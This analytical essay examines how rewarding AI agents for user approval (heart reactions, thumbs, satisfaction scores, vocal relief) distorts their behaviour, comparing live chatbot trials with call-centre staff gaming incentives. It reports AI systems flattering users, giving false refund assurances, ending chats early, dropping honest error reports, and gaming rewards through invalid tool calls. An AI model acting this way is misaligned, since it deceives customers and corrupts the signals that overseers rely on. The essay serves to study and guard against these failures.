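The analogy is most useful for explaining the incentive. Like callers, the crowd workers in Sharma and colleagues' study gave approval without being able to check the facts. The sycophancy studies add evidence from real people that agreeable replies can earn higher ratings and more trust even when they worsen people's judgement.

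It works less well as a guide to testing. Most sycophancy tests give the model a user with a mistaken opinion and count how often the model agrees. The kettle customer has no opinion about whether her refund went through. When she asks, the agent introduces the falsehood. An agent could disagree with every mistaken user and still announce refunds that don't exist. This fits Williams and colleagues' finding that standard sycophancy tests missed the agent that lied about bookings.

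The remedies differ too. Better-informed raters can help with sycophancy, since a medical expert is harder to fool about medicine than a crowd worker. But checking what an agent says about a refund takes access to the payment log, which callers lack, rather than expertise. Cheng and colleagues point out that excessive affirmation of a person's conduct is hard to check against an external truth. A false assurance about a refund is much easier to check, so a company has less excuse for continuing to reward it.

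When a customer later discovers the problem, the company can also get a signal that advice chatbots mostly lack. The kettle customer will probably notice the missing £40 and ring again, and the company can count that repeat call against the first one. If a chatbot wrongly encourages someone in a quarrel, that person may never learn that the advice was bad.

On some calls, the agent both defers to a customer's mistaken belief and gives a false assurance. For example, a customer says that a colleague approved her refund yesterday, and the agent replies, "Yes, that's all gone through," although the order record shows no approval. The findings on warmth and spoken pressure apply most directly to these calls. A company can test for this behavior with a scripted caller and an order record that contradicts her.

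## Live trials of chatbots trained on users' approval

Meta and OpenAI have both trained chatbots partly on real users' approval and reported the results after release. Hume AI claims that its voice interface learns from users' reactions, but its claim doesn't include results. Neither Meta's nor OpenAI's chatbot handled customer-service calls, but Meta's trial is still the closest public evidence on closure cues because its chatbot learned to say goodbye.

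### Meta's heart reactions

Users of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, can press and hold a reply to add a heart, and they do so for about one reply in 1,000. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) turned these hearts into a reward for training.

They preferred hearts to thumbs up because hearts better predicted whether new users would stay. New users who gave hearts to a share of replies 10 percentage points higher had 8 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5 percent for thumbs up. These are correlations, and cheerful people may be more likely both to give positive feedback and to keep using the chatbot.

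The reward model learned from a million replies, a tenth of which had a heart. It uses up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message and the reply to estimate the probability that the reply will get a heart. Given one reply with a heart and one without, it scored the first higher about 85 percent of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests.

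The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual replies, and it sometimes marked down justified refusals. It also counted every reply without a heart as a failure, although most users never react. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) identifies this as a general problem, since such data contain no definite negative examples and the people who react are not a random sample. A call centre has the same problem with customers who skip its survey.

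Han and colleagues then trained three versions of the chatbot, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, each scored by its own reward model. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. For each prompt, the chatbot generated four replies, and training favoured the one with the highest score. The researchers then randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected about a million prompts for each.

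| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Heart reactions, compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare. A million prompts produced about 1,000 of them for the baseline, 1,100 for the moderate version and 1,280 for the aggressive one. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gain over the baseline runs from about 1 to 19 percent for the moderate version and from 19 to 37 percent for the aggressive one. These ranges are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if each prompt were independent. The trial assigned whole users to each version, and one enthusiastic user can give many hearts. Chance could explain the moderate version's gain but almost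 certainly doesn't explain the aggressive version's.

The replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but not longer. Both heart-trained versions also ended replies with follow-up questions, such as "How can I help you further?", about half as often. In one example, a user says hello, and the chatbot answers that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. In another, a user types gibberish several times, and the aggressive version says goodbye after nearly every message.

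Han and colleagues saw obvious reward hacking only in the aggressive version and considered the moderate one a healthy balance. For a call centre, I would worry more about the shortage of questions, which was just as severe in the moderate version. A question the agent never asked is harder to notice in a transcript than five goodbyes in a row. If the agent asked the kettle customer whether she could see the refund in her account, she might discover the problem while still on the line.

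The goodbyes came from the way people use hearts. Users tended to give one when they had got what they wanted and were about to leave. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. Saying goodbye accompanied users' satisfaction but had not necessarily caused it, and the reward model had no data to distinguish the two. After training, the chatbot said goodbye in conversations that nobody was trying to end.

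Call-centre data would have the same problem. Agents mostly say "you're all set" on calls where the refund has gone through, so a model that predicts CSAT would learn to score the phrase highly. The voice agent can then earn that score by saying it after a failed refund.

The goodbyes can explain only a small part of the increase in hearts. Even if including "bye" really doubled a reply's chance of getting a heart, raising the share of replies containing it from 0.72 to 2.8 percent would add only about 2 percent to the total, which rose 28 percent. The rest of the increase presumably came from the warmer tone and from closing lines that don't use the word. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where a warmer tone may be much of what people want.

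Nobody measured whether users got the help they came for. Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell 4 percent for the moderate version and 16 percent for the aggressive one, but their helpfulness score is another reward model's prediction of what trained annotators would prefer. Only the difference between two such scores matters, so the percentages mean little. The aggressive version scored 0.25 below the baseline. If the usual reward-model formula fits these scores, the loss was real but modest, since annotators would prefer the baseline's reply to the aggressive version's about 56 percent of the time and to the moderate version's about 52 percent of the time.

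In training, hearts and helpfulness had separate sets of prompts, so a reply could score well on hearts without being helpful. Han and colleagues propose rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. They expect this to allow a goodbye when the user is leaving and block it otherwise, but they left testing it to future work. Instead, they limited the problem by trying different weights.

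The proposal would probably stop an agent from hanging up on confused callers, but it wouldn't help the kettle customer if the helpfulness score came only from the transcript.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On the night of Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

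OpenAI's short first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data probably made the shift toward sycophancy larger.

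This explanation is plausible and fits the evidence that people's ratings can favour agreement, but OpenAI did not prove it. The company called it an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". OpenAI did not report comparing the model with one given the same update without the thumbs data, which it would need to do to isolate the data's effect. Meta's three versions differed only in the weight on hearts, so there is much stronger evidence that rewarding hearts produced more goodbyes than that rewarding thumbs up produced flattery.

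Approval's role in the decision to release the update is better documented. The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, including those for behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, reported that the model felt slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although researchers at the company were already studying related problems. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

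In Hill and Valentino-DeVries's New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, as carried by Khaleej Times, four employees said that users preferred the new model's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone objected that the model was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate people. The company overruled the team after seeing the A/B test results, according to Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*.

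Even if the thumbs data had no effect in training, users' approval helped select a sycophantic model. A company that chooses between voice agents by customer satisfaction scores (CSAT) can make the same mistake.

OpenAI announced several changes to how it releases models:

- Problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality can now block a launch, even when the A/B test looks good.
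- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- The judgement of people who try out the model by hand carries more weight.
- Some updates will first go to volunteers who want to give feedback.

It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news article from October 2026, reports that the share of sycophantic replies in OpenAI's own targeted tests has since fallen from 14.5 percent for GPT-4o to under 6 percent for GPT-5. The figures don't show which of the changes caused the drop.

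A call centre could copy most of this list, but its testers would also need the payment records. Flattery is visible in the replies, which helps explain how OpenAI could recognise it within days.

### Engagement and coding

Training a chatbot on a different signal, such as engagement, can have the opposite effect. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 generations of chatbots for social conversation on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, trained with reward models that estimate users' engagement. Seven of the eight newly deployed models had higher engagement than the baseline in seven-day A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in breadth of engagement and 19.4 percent in depth. The models also followed instructions better.

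Longer conversations usually mean more engagement, so training a chatbot for engagement gives it little reward for saying goodbye early. Users tended to give hearts at the end of a conversation, and training on hearts made conversations end sooner. Call-centre scores are more like hearts, because the survey and the relief in a customer's voice both come at the end of the call. Companies also save money when calls are short. These incentives would push a voice agent towards ending calls sooner.

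Composer, a coding model from the software company Cursor, is the live system that works most like a voice agent. Like a voice agent, it acts through tool calls. According to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's account, the company turns users' reactions into rewards and releases a retrained version every five hours. In one round of improvements, users kept the model's edits 2.28 percent more often and sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

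Composer also learned two ways to avoid a bad score. Cursor had been discarding training examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid calls. Unlike Meta's chatbot, which had learned to ask too few questions, Composer also learned to ask unnecessary ones, because they postponed edits that users might dislike.

A company that trains a voice agent could easily create the first loophole by sending the survey only after calls the agent finishes alone and leaving all other calls out of the training data. The agent would then never get a low rating for handing a difficult refund to a person or losing the connection. The company can close this loophole by scoring every call, including those that ended early.

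Cursor argues that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live training than in simulation, because real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving. That is fair for programmers, who can run the code and see whether it works, but a customer waiting for a refund can't tell as quickly whether the agent helped.

### How people rate conversations that may harm them

Ratings from ordinary use can show what people approve of, even when no model is trained on them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, examined more than 500,000 conversations with its assistant Claude that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. A Claude model flagged conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or make personal decisions for them. In one pattern, Claude confirmed a user's belief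 that they were the target of organised surveillance.

Users gave the flagged conversations a higher share of thumbs up than conversations in general. This was true of all three kinds of risk.

The researchers also checked the conversations for signs that users had come to harm. When users seemed to have adopted a false belief, their ratings were still above average. When they seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a family member a message Claude had written, their ratings were well below average, and many said they regretted it. The two groups resemble the kettle customer before and after she checks her account.

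But this result partly follows from how the researchers identified harm. They counted grateful remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" as signs of a false belief, and complaints such as "you made me do stupid things" as signs of a harmful action. Grateful people tend to give a thumbs up and regretful people a thumbs down, whatever the chatbot did. Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment is better evidence that ratings change once people know the outcome, because the same people rated the service before and after they found out.

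Users who leave ratings may not be typical, and Anthropic notes that people are more likely to rate conversations that stand out as very good or very bad. The study also can't show how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Severe cases were rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, about 1 in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs.

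In most of the conversations that could distort beliefs, Claude agreed with something the user already thought, and it rarely made up facts. The study is therefore better evidence about voice agents deferring to callers than about them inventing refunds.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited harmful replies and generated 32 replies to each. As the reward model picked from more of these replies, the share of its picks that were harmful didn't change much. It neither amplified nor corrected the preference in users' raw ratings. A call centre that blends its satisfaction score with a general quality score might similarly end up with an agent that gives about as many false assurances as it did before training.

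## Field studies of call-centre staff judged by scores

Call centres scored their staff long before they scored software. Staff have earned bonuses for short calls, for successes they reported themselves and for high customer ratings, and some found ways to get the bonuses without doing the work. The evidence on false claims of success is fairly good because economists have run experiments on them. The best evidence on calls cut short comes from one bank's records, and the evidence on satisfaction ratings is mostly theory, surveys and anecdote.

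### False claims of success

Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, ran a field experiment at a firm whose staff telephoned people to ask for donations. Staff recorded the pledges they received and earned more when they recorded more, so they could raise their pay by entering false ones. To deter this, the firm called back some of the supposed donors to check that they had made a pledge.

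The experiment varied how closely the firm appeared to check. The firm kept ringing donors back, but changed how many of the false claims it reported to the call centres. The researchers could therefore count false claims even where staff had little reason to fear detection.

They were testing what they call the "rational cheater" model, the usual assumption in economics that workers cheat whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected cost. A significant fraction of the staff fitted the model and made more false claims when checking seemed to fall, but a substantial proportion didn't respond to the change. Staff who felt the firm was unfair or uncaring towards them were more likely to take advantage of the reduced checking.

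The earlier calculation of what a check has to cost assumed someone who cheats whenever they expect to gain from it. Some people in a real workforce behave this way, but many do not.

These workers deceived their employer, not the person on the phone. Reporting a false pledge is therefore most like a voice agent falsely recording "refund issued" in its own call notes. It is weaker evidence of what staff will tell a customer.

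*The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* describes a later experiment with more than 80 workers and 6,500 calls to donors. Some workers received a fixed wage, while others received pay based on their performance relative to their colleagues. Relative pay raised productivity, but it also caused considerable cheating and sabotage of co-workers. A manager who saw only the reported totals would have been partly right to conclude that the new pay scheme worked, but would have missed the misconduct.

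### AOL's bonuses for "saves"

The human case most like the kettle call comes from America Online (AOL), which had 21 million subscribers in the United States in 2005. Most people who wanted to cancel phoned AOL. If the caller agreed to stay, AOL counted the subscriber as "saved".

Chief Marketer's *AOL's Settlement With Eliot Spitzer* describes the bonus rules that New York's Attorney General found at AOL. Staff in the cancellation team received generous bonuses if they saved 49 percent of callers. Those who fell short got no bonus and could lose their chance of promotion. A 2003 company guide described an employee called Johnny Saver, who in one month recorded 655 saves that lasted 24 hours and 320 that lasted 90 days, and received a bonus of $3,115.

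About 300 New Yorkers complained that AOL had ignored their cancellations and kept billing them. A spokesman for the Attorney General said that bonuses for "saves", or retained customers, led many employees to make cancelling difficult or ignore the request (CBS News, *AOL Settles Cancellations Suit*). In August 2005, AOL agreed to pay $1.25 million and to stop requiring a minimum number of saves for a bonus. It did not admit wrongdoing (Out-Law, *AOL pays $1.25 million to settle cancellation probe*).

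The Florida Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance*, a later settlement, lists complaints that AOL staff had told customers their accounts would be cancelled and then left them open. Other customers said that staff had misled them about how to cancel, or had passed them from one person to another without cancelling their accounts. These are allegations, and AOL admitted nothing in Florida either.

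A false assurance would have scored well on AOL's own measure. Suppose an employee tells a customer that the account is closed but logs the call as a save. The customer has no reason to ring again within 24 hours, so the save stands. It could stand for 90 days if she doesn't read her card statements. The longer window catches more of these cases, but like a recontact measure, it still counts a call as a success if the customer doesn't get back in touch.

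AOL already had safeguards. After a 2003 settlement with federal regulators, it sent retained customers a letter confirming that they had agreed to stay. The Florida document also describes a script that repeated the agreement back to the customer, a cancellation form in the letter, monitoring of calls, and statistical checks for employees with unusual results. Customers still complained, and AOL then dropped save rates from its pay formula and paid bonuses only for long-term saves that an outside party had verified.

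The trouble did not stop at once. BetaNews' *Eliot Spitzer 'Concerned' With AOL* (2006) describes a recorded call in which a customer said "cancel" 21 times and the employee still refused to cancel. AOL dismissed the employee. The following year it settled with 48 states and the District of Columbia for $3 million, according to the Arizona Attorney General's *Terry Goddard Announces $3 Million Settlement with America Online* (2007). Many of the complaints behind that settlement may date from before the pay change, however.

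We can't tell from this case how common the behaviour was. AOL had 1.9 million subscribers in New York, so 300 complaints come to about one for every 6,300 subscribers, but most people who have trouble cancelling never write to an attorney general. There was also no comparison group of staff without bonuses. AOL's bonus set staff against the customer, because she wanted to leave and they earned money if she stayed. A satisfaction reward creates less conflict, because the easiest way to please a customer who wants a refund is usually to give her one.

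### Hanging up on customers

Brown, Gans and colleagues (2005), in *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center*, studied queues using a year of calls to an Israeli bank's small call centre in 1999. From January to October, 7 percent of the calls that reached a member of staff lasted less than 10 seconds. The manager discovered that the main cause was staff hanging up on customers to get extra rest. The bank took steps to stop this in October, and in November and December the figure was 2 percent.

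Between 24,000 and 32,000 callers reached a person each month. If the whole drop came from hang-ups, staff had been cutting off roughly 1,200 to 1,600 customers a month. The centre had at most 13 regular staff and five internet specialists on duty at a time.

Agents at this bank hung up on customers to get rest, and Brown and colleagues don't attribute this to a bonus. They say that hanging up is not uncommon in general, and that it often results from pay schemes that put too much weight on short calls or on the number of calls handled. That explanation is plausible, though the bank's data don't test it. If an ordinary call takes three minutes, hanging up after five seconds on one call in 20 cuts the average by about nine seconds and leaves time for more calls.

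A customer whose call ends after five seconds knows that nobody helped her and will probably ring back angry, so hang-ups show up in complaints and repeat calls. False assurances tend to go unnoticed, and subtler ways of saving time are also harder to detect than hang-ups. *Your WEM Strategy Isn't Improving Engagement* (Carter, 2026), a trade article, describes staff who rush an explanation or skip the question that would have uncovered the real problem. Carter expects the same of an automated agent rewarded for containment or fast resolution, since it can end a call without solving anything. The article offers no data, but Meta's chatbot trained on heart reactions did ask fewer follow-up questions.

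### When paying for satisfaction works

Hauser, Simester and Wernerfelt made a respectable case for paying staff on satisfaction in *Customer Satisfaction Incentives* (1994). The paper presents a mathematical model of a firm whose employees plan less far ahead than the firm does.

Suppose a clerk can spend ten minutes sorting out a customer's bill. Doing so gains the firm nothing this month but keeps her business for years. The clerk plans to leave in the spring and earns a commission on this month's sales, so he has no reason to bother. If the customer notices his effort and gives him a high rating, a bonus based on ratings pays him now for work that benefits the firm later. In effect, the firm uses the customer's reaction to see how its staff divide their effort between the short and the long term.

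The rating deserves more weight the more precisely the firm can measure satisfaction and the more strongly staff focus on the short term. Staff who already care about next year's business need less incentive to satisfy customers.

The argument holds only if the customer notices good work before it produces a result. She can probably tell that the clerk is going through her bill line by line, but the kettle customer doesn't know whether a refund request succeeded, so her rating gives no early sign of it.

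*Customer Satisfaction Incentives* also recommends surveying former and potential customers as well as current ones, partly because staff can otherwise raise the average by driving away people who complain. A call centre that surveys only callers who stayed to the end similarly misses those who hung up. The paper recommends measuring groups of customers separately and weighting their ratings differently when satisfaction is easier to measure in some groups than in others. For a voice agent, that could mean giving more weight to ratings of password resets, where the customer has already tried the new password, and much less to ratings of refunds.

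*Learning from Service Experience Ratings* (Fay and Kozehgaran, 2025) presents a newer model that separates experience quality, such as friendliness and attention, from credence quality, which customers can't judge, such as whether a mechanic repaired the brakes properly. A rating given straight after the visit reflects only experience quality. The worker chooses how much effort to put into each, and supplies credence quality only out of altruism. The model closely resembles the multitask argument but adds the customer's view of the service.

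In this model, ratings raise the business's profit when surveys are cheap, most customers appreciate friendly effort, customers expect little, and satisfied customers bring in a lot of future profit. Restaurants and hair salons fit these conditions well. Fay and Kozehgaran also find cases where ratings don't raise profit even if they cost nothing to collect, such as when the workers are already very altruistic.

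Ratings can become more valuable when customers care most about the hidden work, because conscientious mechanics are already repairing the brakes and a little more friendliness is enough to make an adequate visit satisfying. This helps explain how satisfaction pay could do good in a workshop or a call centre. But the mechanics repair the brakes out of altruism, and the rating does nothing to encourage that.

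They also advise businesses not to aim for top ratings, since a reliable 3 out of 5 can be more profitable when the hidden work matters most. A company could apply this advice by capping its agent's satisfaction reward. Suppose callers give a 2 when they hear that the refund failed and a 5 after a false assurance. The false assurance earns three points more than the truth. If every rating above 3 counts as a 3, it earns only one point more, so a smaller penalty for false assurances can offset the remaining incentive.

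Both papers are mathematical, so they show when satisfaction pay could improve service and not how often it does.

### Asking customers for top marks

Staff can also ask customers directly for high ratings. Lean Blog's *Car Dealer Service Departments* (2025) quotes a car owner who received a message from a service adviser asking for "all 10's" on the manufacturer's survey. The adviser explained that anything below a 9 counted as a 0 and that the survey was a personal report card. The owner had been happy with the service but was uncomfortable about the message.

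TrueDelta, a website for car buyers, asked its users what dealers had said about such surveys. Quirk's, a magazine for market researchers, reported the results in more detail:

| What the salesperson or manager said | Share of buyers |
|---|---|
| Nothing about a survey | 25% |
| Only that a survey would come | 30% |
| Asked to put problems right instead of having them reported | 36% |
| Asked for perfect scores, without begging | 28% |
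| Begged for perfect scores | 8% |
| Said a bonus depended on perfect scores | 9% |

Among buyers who filled in the manufacturer's survey, 36 percent gave perfect scores throughout and another 52 percent gave scores above average. TrueDelta calls this clear evidence of grade inflation, but the figures don't compare buyers whom dealers had asked for high scores with buyers they hadn't. Some of the dealers may also have served their customers well.

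Quirk's also points out that the most common request, to let the dealer address any problem first, might count as good service. Similarly, a voice agent that asks "Is there anything that would stop you giving us a 5?" might prompt the customer to check her account before she hangs up.

Asking for top marks may not work. In *The Effect of Requests for Positive Evaluations on Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2014), Jones, Taylor and Reynolds had people read about a purchase and imagine themselves as the customer. Those whose imagined salesperson asked for a positive evaluation reported lower satisfaction than the others, 6.82 against 7.23 on a nine-point scale, according to Dawn (2014). The researchers attribute this to reactance, the tendency to resist when one feels pushed.

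The difference is about 5 percent of the scale, and nobody in the experiment faced a real person whose bonus depended on the score. A customer might feel slightly worse about the visit and still give the adviser a 10 out of kindness. The score would be most misleading in that case, which the experiment doesn't measure.

Staff may also do favours in exchange for good ratings. Hauser, Simester and Wernerfelt (1997), in *Side payments in marketing*, analysed a firm in which salespeople rate the colleagues who support them. They proved that when one group of employees rates another, there is almost always an incentive for side payments, and that managers may be unable to design a ratings-based reward that removes it. They also proved that side payments need not reduce profit, because in theory the firm can adjust the rewards to allow for them.

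The proof is about colleagues, so applying it to customers is an extrapolation. A clerk who can waive a £10 fee has an obvious way to improve a rating at no personal cost. None of these studies measured how often staff do this, but fee waivers are recorded in the company's accounts, so a call centre can compare how much each employee, or each version of a voice agent, gives away.

Bain & Company's *Your best employees work for love not money* declines to applaud companies that build customer feedback directly into everyone's incentives. This is a consultancy's opinion, but it is notable because Bain helped create one of the most popular measures of such feedback and could be expected to recommend using it to set pay.

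### Staff and trained models

A reward that penalises long calls gives a voice agent an incentive to hang up, similar to the one the bank's staff had, particularly if calls that end early are also left out of the survey. The parallel is not direct, because the staff wanted a rest and a voice agent doesn't.

The role of conscience is harder to apply to voice agents. Many of the workers in the donation experiment stayed honest when checking seemed to decrease, and missing a bonus didn't change their characters, whereas training does something like that to a model. The booking agent trained by Williams and colleagues reported errors honestly at first but stopped within a few rounds. A supplier's safety training may work like a conscience at first, but the company's reward then adjusts the same parameters that store it.

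Staff also differ from one another, while a company may run a single model on every call. If 30 of 100 clerks would lie about a refund, most callers still reach an honest one, but if the company's only voice agent learns to lie about refunds, it lies to every customer with a failed refund, or at least to every customer of the kind it has learned to deceive. The share of dishonest workers in a field study is therefore weak evidence of how often a trained agent would give false assurances. However, a company can test an agent on the same failed refund a thousand times before the agent takes a call, which it could not do with a clerk.

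Expecting a check can be enough to change how people behave. In the donation experiment, the firm changed behaviour by altering what it reported to the call centres, while it continued to find false claims that it did not report. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a check deters an agent only if the result changes its reward. If a company audits 5 percent of calls and files the findings in a quarterly report, its staff may become more careful, but the audits won't affect the next version of its voice agent unless someone uses the findings to train or select it.

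In the experiment with relative pay, the employer could reduce cheating by adding a bonus, perhaps because workers returned the goodwill. But adding the same amount to a model's reward for every call would not change which replies it learns to give, since training depends on the differences between rewards.

The reasoning about time horizons in *Customer Satisfaction Incentives* carries over better. A clerk's horizon depends on when he expects to leave, while a voice agent's horizon in training ends when the company calculates the reward. If the company calculates it as the customer hangs up, the agent is more short-sighted than any clerk who might have to answer when she rings back. Delaying the score until the outcome is known, as in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, lengthens the agent's horizon.

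Begging for top marks is the trick least likely to carry over to voice agents in the same form, because the adviser's message relied on the customer's sympathy for someone with a job to protect, and a voice agent has no pay to lose. It could still learn to ask for a 5, or to claim that it will suffer without one, but a search of the transcripts would find either. Warm closing words that lead customers to rate a call before their money arrives would be much harder to find that way, because honest agents use them too.

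## Validation studies: do tone and ratings show whether a customer was helped?

A company that rewards its voice agent when callers sound relieved is inferring an emotion from the caller's voice, satisfaction from the emotion, and a solved problem from the satisfaction. Errors build up across these three steps. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that neither helps to predict the other. If the errors at each step were unrelated, the correlations would multiply, so three steps at a respectable 0.6 each would leave a correlation of only 0.22 between the customer's voice and whether she got her £40.

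### From voice to emotion

Software still misreads most emotions in speech. For *VocalAffectBench*, Debaupte, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) had people record the same short script in three different emotions, so that the words gave no clue to the emotion. Six current audio models then chose one of seven emotions for each of 280 clips. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, was right 44 percent of the time. The average was 35 percent, and random guessing would score 14 percent.

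The models answered "neutral" in more than half of their mistakes. Relief was not among the seven options, and the closest was happiness. The models recognised 41 percent of the happy clips, and 40 percent of their "happy" answers were correct.

The speakers in that test were acting, and emotion is harder to detect in people who aren't. *MAJIC* (2026) reports that one leading method's accuracy fell from about 85 percent on professional actors to 65 percent on people with no acting training. A second method, which analyzed the words as well as the audio, fell from 88 to 44 percent. Much of the research still relies on actors. *Unrequited Emotions* (2026) found that most of the papers it surveyed relied on six datasets, four of which consist of acted speech.

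*ABHINAYA* (2025) describes a system built for a competition on natural speech from podcasts. It scored 44 out of 100 at recognising eight emotions, against 33 for the organisers' own system. The score combines how often a system finds each emotion with how often it is right when it names that emotion, averaged over all eight. *Test-Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) tried several ways of adjusting an existing model to more natural speech while the model was running, and most brought minimal improvement.

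The evidence closest to a customer-service call comes from *Does the Voice Matter?* (Michael, Ellis and colleagues, 2026), which studied follow-up calls between eye patients and a voice agent already in use. Most of the researchers work at Ufonia, which supplied the recordings. Three listeners judged whether the patient sounded frustrated in each of 150 turns, and audio-capable language models then attempted the same task.

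The models scored about 8 percentage points lower on these calls than on acted speech with turns of similar length. Phone audio quality probably doesn't explain the gap, since passing the acted recordings through a simulated phone line hardly changed the results.

Real patients also said less at a time, with about 59 percent of their turns one or two words long, compared with 13 percent in the acted dataset. In two of the calls, patients answered "Some of the time", and the listeners heard frustration in only one of those answers. A model working from the transcript can't tell them apart. In a larger set of 30 calls, 39 one-word turns sounded frustrated to human listeners, but five models working from the transcript each detected only three or four.

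Audio helped the models only under some conditions. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 23 of the 39 when told to listen for delivery, but only 4 when given the general instructions used for the transcript. Even when told to listen for delivery, three of the five models, including a newer Gemini, scored lower overall with audio than with the transcript. Access to audio doesn't guarantee that a detector works, so a company should test the exact model and instructions it plans to use.

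Michael and colleagues chose calls that were likely to contain frustration, so their figures don't show how common it is. The models also processed each turn alone, whereas the listeners could hear the turns around it. The study covers frustration but not relief. But callers often end with something like "Okay. Thanks. Bye," so an estimate of how the customer felt at the end may rest on the kind of turn that software classifies least accurately.

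An agent could also raise its score without pleasing anyone when the software misses frustration. If the software catches frustration mainly in longer answers, an agent that asks only yes-or-no questions will seem to have calmer callers. This is only a prediction, but a company could test it by tracking the length of callers' answers across versions of its agent.

There is less evidence on differences between groups of speakers. All the speakers in the test by Debaupte and colleagues had a General American accent, so it can't show how well the models would recognize emotion in a caller from Glasgow or Lagos. Hume AI's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (2026), announcing a test of more than 40 voice models, reports that models still struggle with accented speech and that some respond to the words but miss the tone. The company sells such tests, and its remark about accents is about the models'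 performance in general, not only how well they recognize emotion.

Uneven accuracy would matter more in training than on a manager's dashboard. If the software classifies most callers with a certain accent as neutral, whatever happens on the call, the agent earns the same reward for good and bad calls with them. Training then does little to teach it to serve those customers well.

Even a system that detected expressions perfectly could misread feelings. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett and colleagues, 2019), a review of research on facial movements, concluded that people show the same emotion in different ways, that one expression can accompany several emotions, and that culture and situation affect both. These findings plausibly extend to voices. A customer who says "lovely, thank you" in a bright voice may be relieved, or she may just be polite and in a hurry.

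In the kettle call, though, the main problem is that the company takes the customer's relief as proof that she was helped. She really is relieved, so the company misses the false assurance.

### From tone to satisfaction

*What sentiment analysis can't see* (Potteiger, 2026) reports the largest recent comparison of tone with customers' own ratings, covering 70,450 written support conversations at an online fundraising platform. Potteiger works for Dimension Labs, which sells the kind of analysis that performed best in the study, so the company had an interest in the result.

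GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI, processed every conversation several times with separate instructions. One pass labelled the tone of the customer's messages as positive, neutral or negative, and another estimated the customer's satisfaction from 1 to 5. Customers had rated only 3,911 of the conversations (5.55 percent), and Potteiger used those ratings to check both the tone labels and the satisfaction estimates. A low rating here means 1, 2 or 3.

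| | Tone | Estimated satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the customer's rating | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Flagged conversations that the customer had rated low | 29% | 51% |
| Low-rated conversations that the reading flagged | 30% | 31% |

Only 9 percent of all rated conversations had a low rating, so the 29 percent among those with a negative tone is about three times the overall rate. Tone therefore carries information about satisfaction. It may have done worse than the other measure partly because it has three levels instead of five, which makes it harder to match a five-point rating closely.

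The last row of the table matters most for a reward because it shows that both readings missed about 70 percent of the unhappy customers. An agent given full reward whenever the customer didn't sound negative would have received it for about 250 of the 355 customers who gave a low rating. One customer wrote that a donation had gone out twice and that no refund was coming. GPT-5.4 labelled the tone neutral and estimated satisfaction at 4, but the customer's rating was 1.

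Tone and estimated satisfaction disagreed in 44 percent of all conversations. In almost all of these disagreements, the customer sounded neutral or negative but GPT-5.4 judged them to be satisfied. The kettle call has the reverse error, because the customer sounds pleased but has not been helped. Positive tone with low estimated satisfaction was comparatively rare.

Customers who type short, factual messages about a login problem don't sound enthusiastic when it is fixed, so a reward for positive tone would often fail to credit good work. An agent trained on that reward might learn to try to draw enthusiasm from customers who were already content.

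But the comparison can't rule out the error in the kettle call. The 44 percent comes from comparing two readings of the same text by the same model, which had no information about what happened afterwards in either case. A customer who believes a false assurance sounds pleased and gives a high rating, and GPT-5.4 labels her as satisfied. All three measures agree, so she would appear in the study as a success.

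Potteiger also reports that in 43,704 conversations, the largest group, the customer seemed satisfied but had mentioned a concrete problem. Most people contact support because they have a problem, so this figure doesn't show whether anyone solved it.

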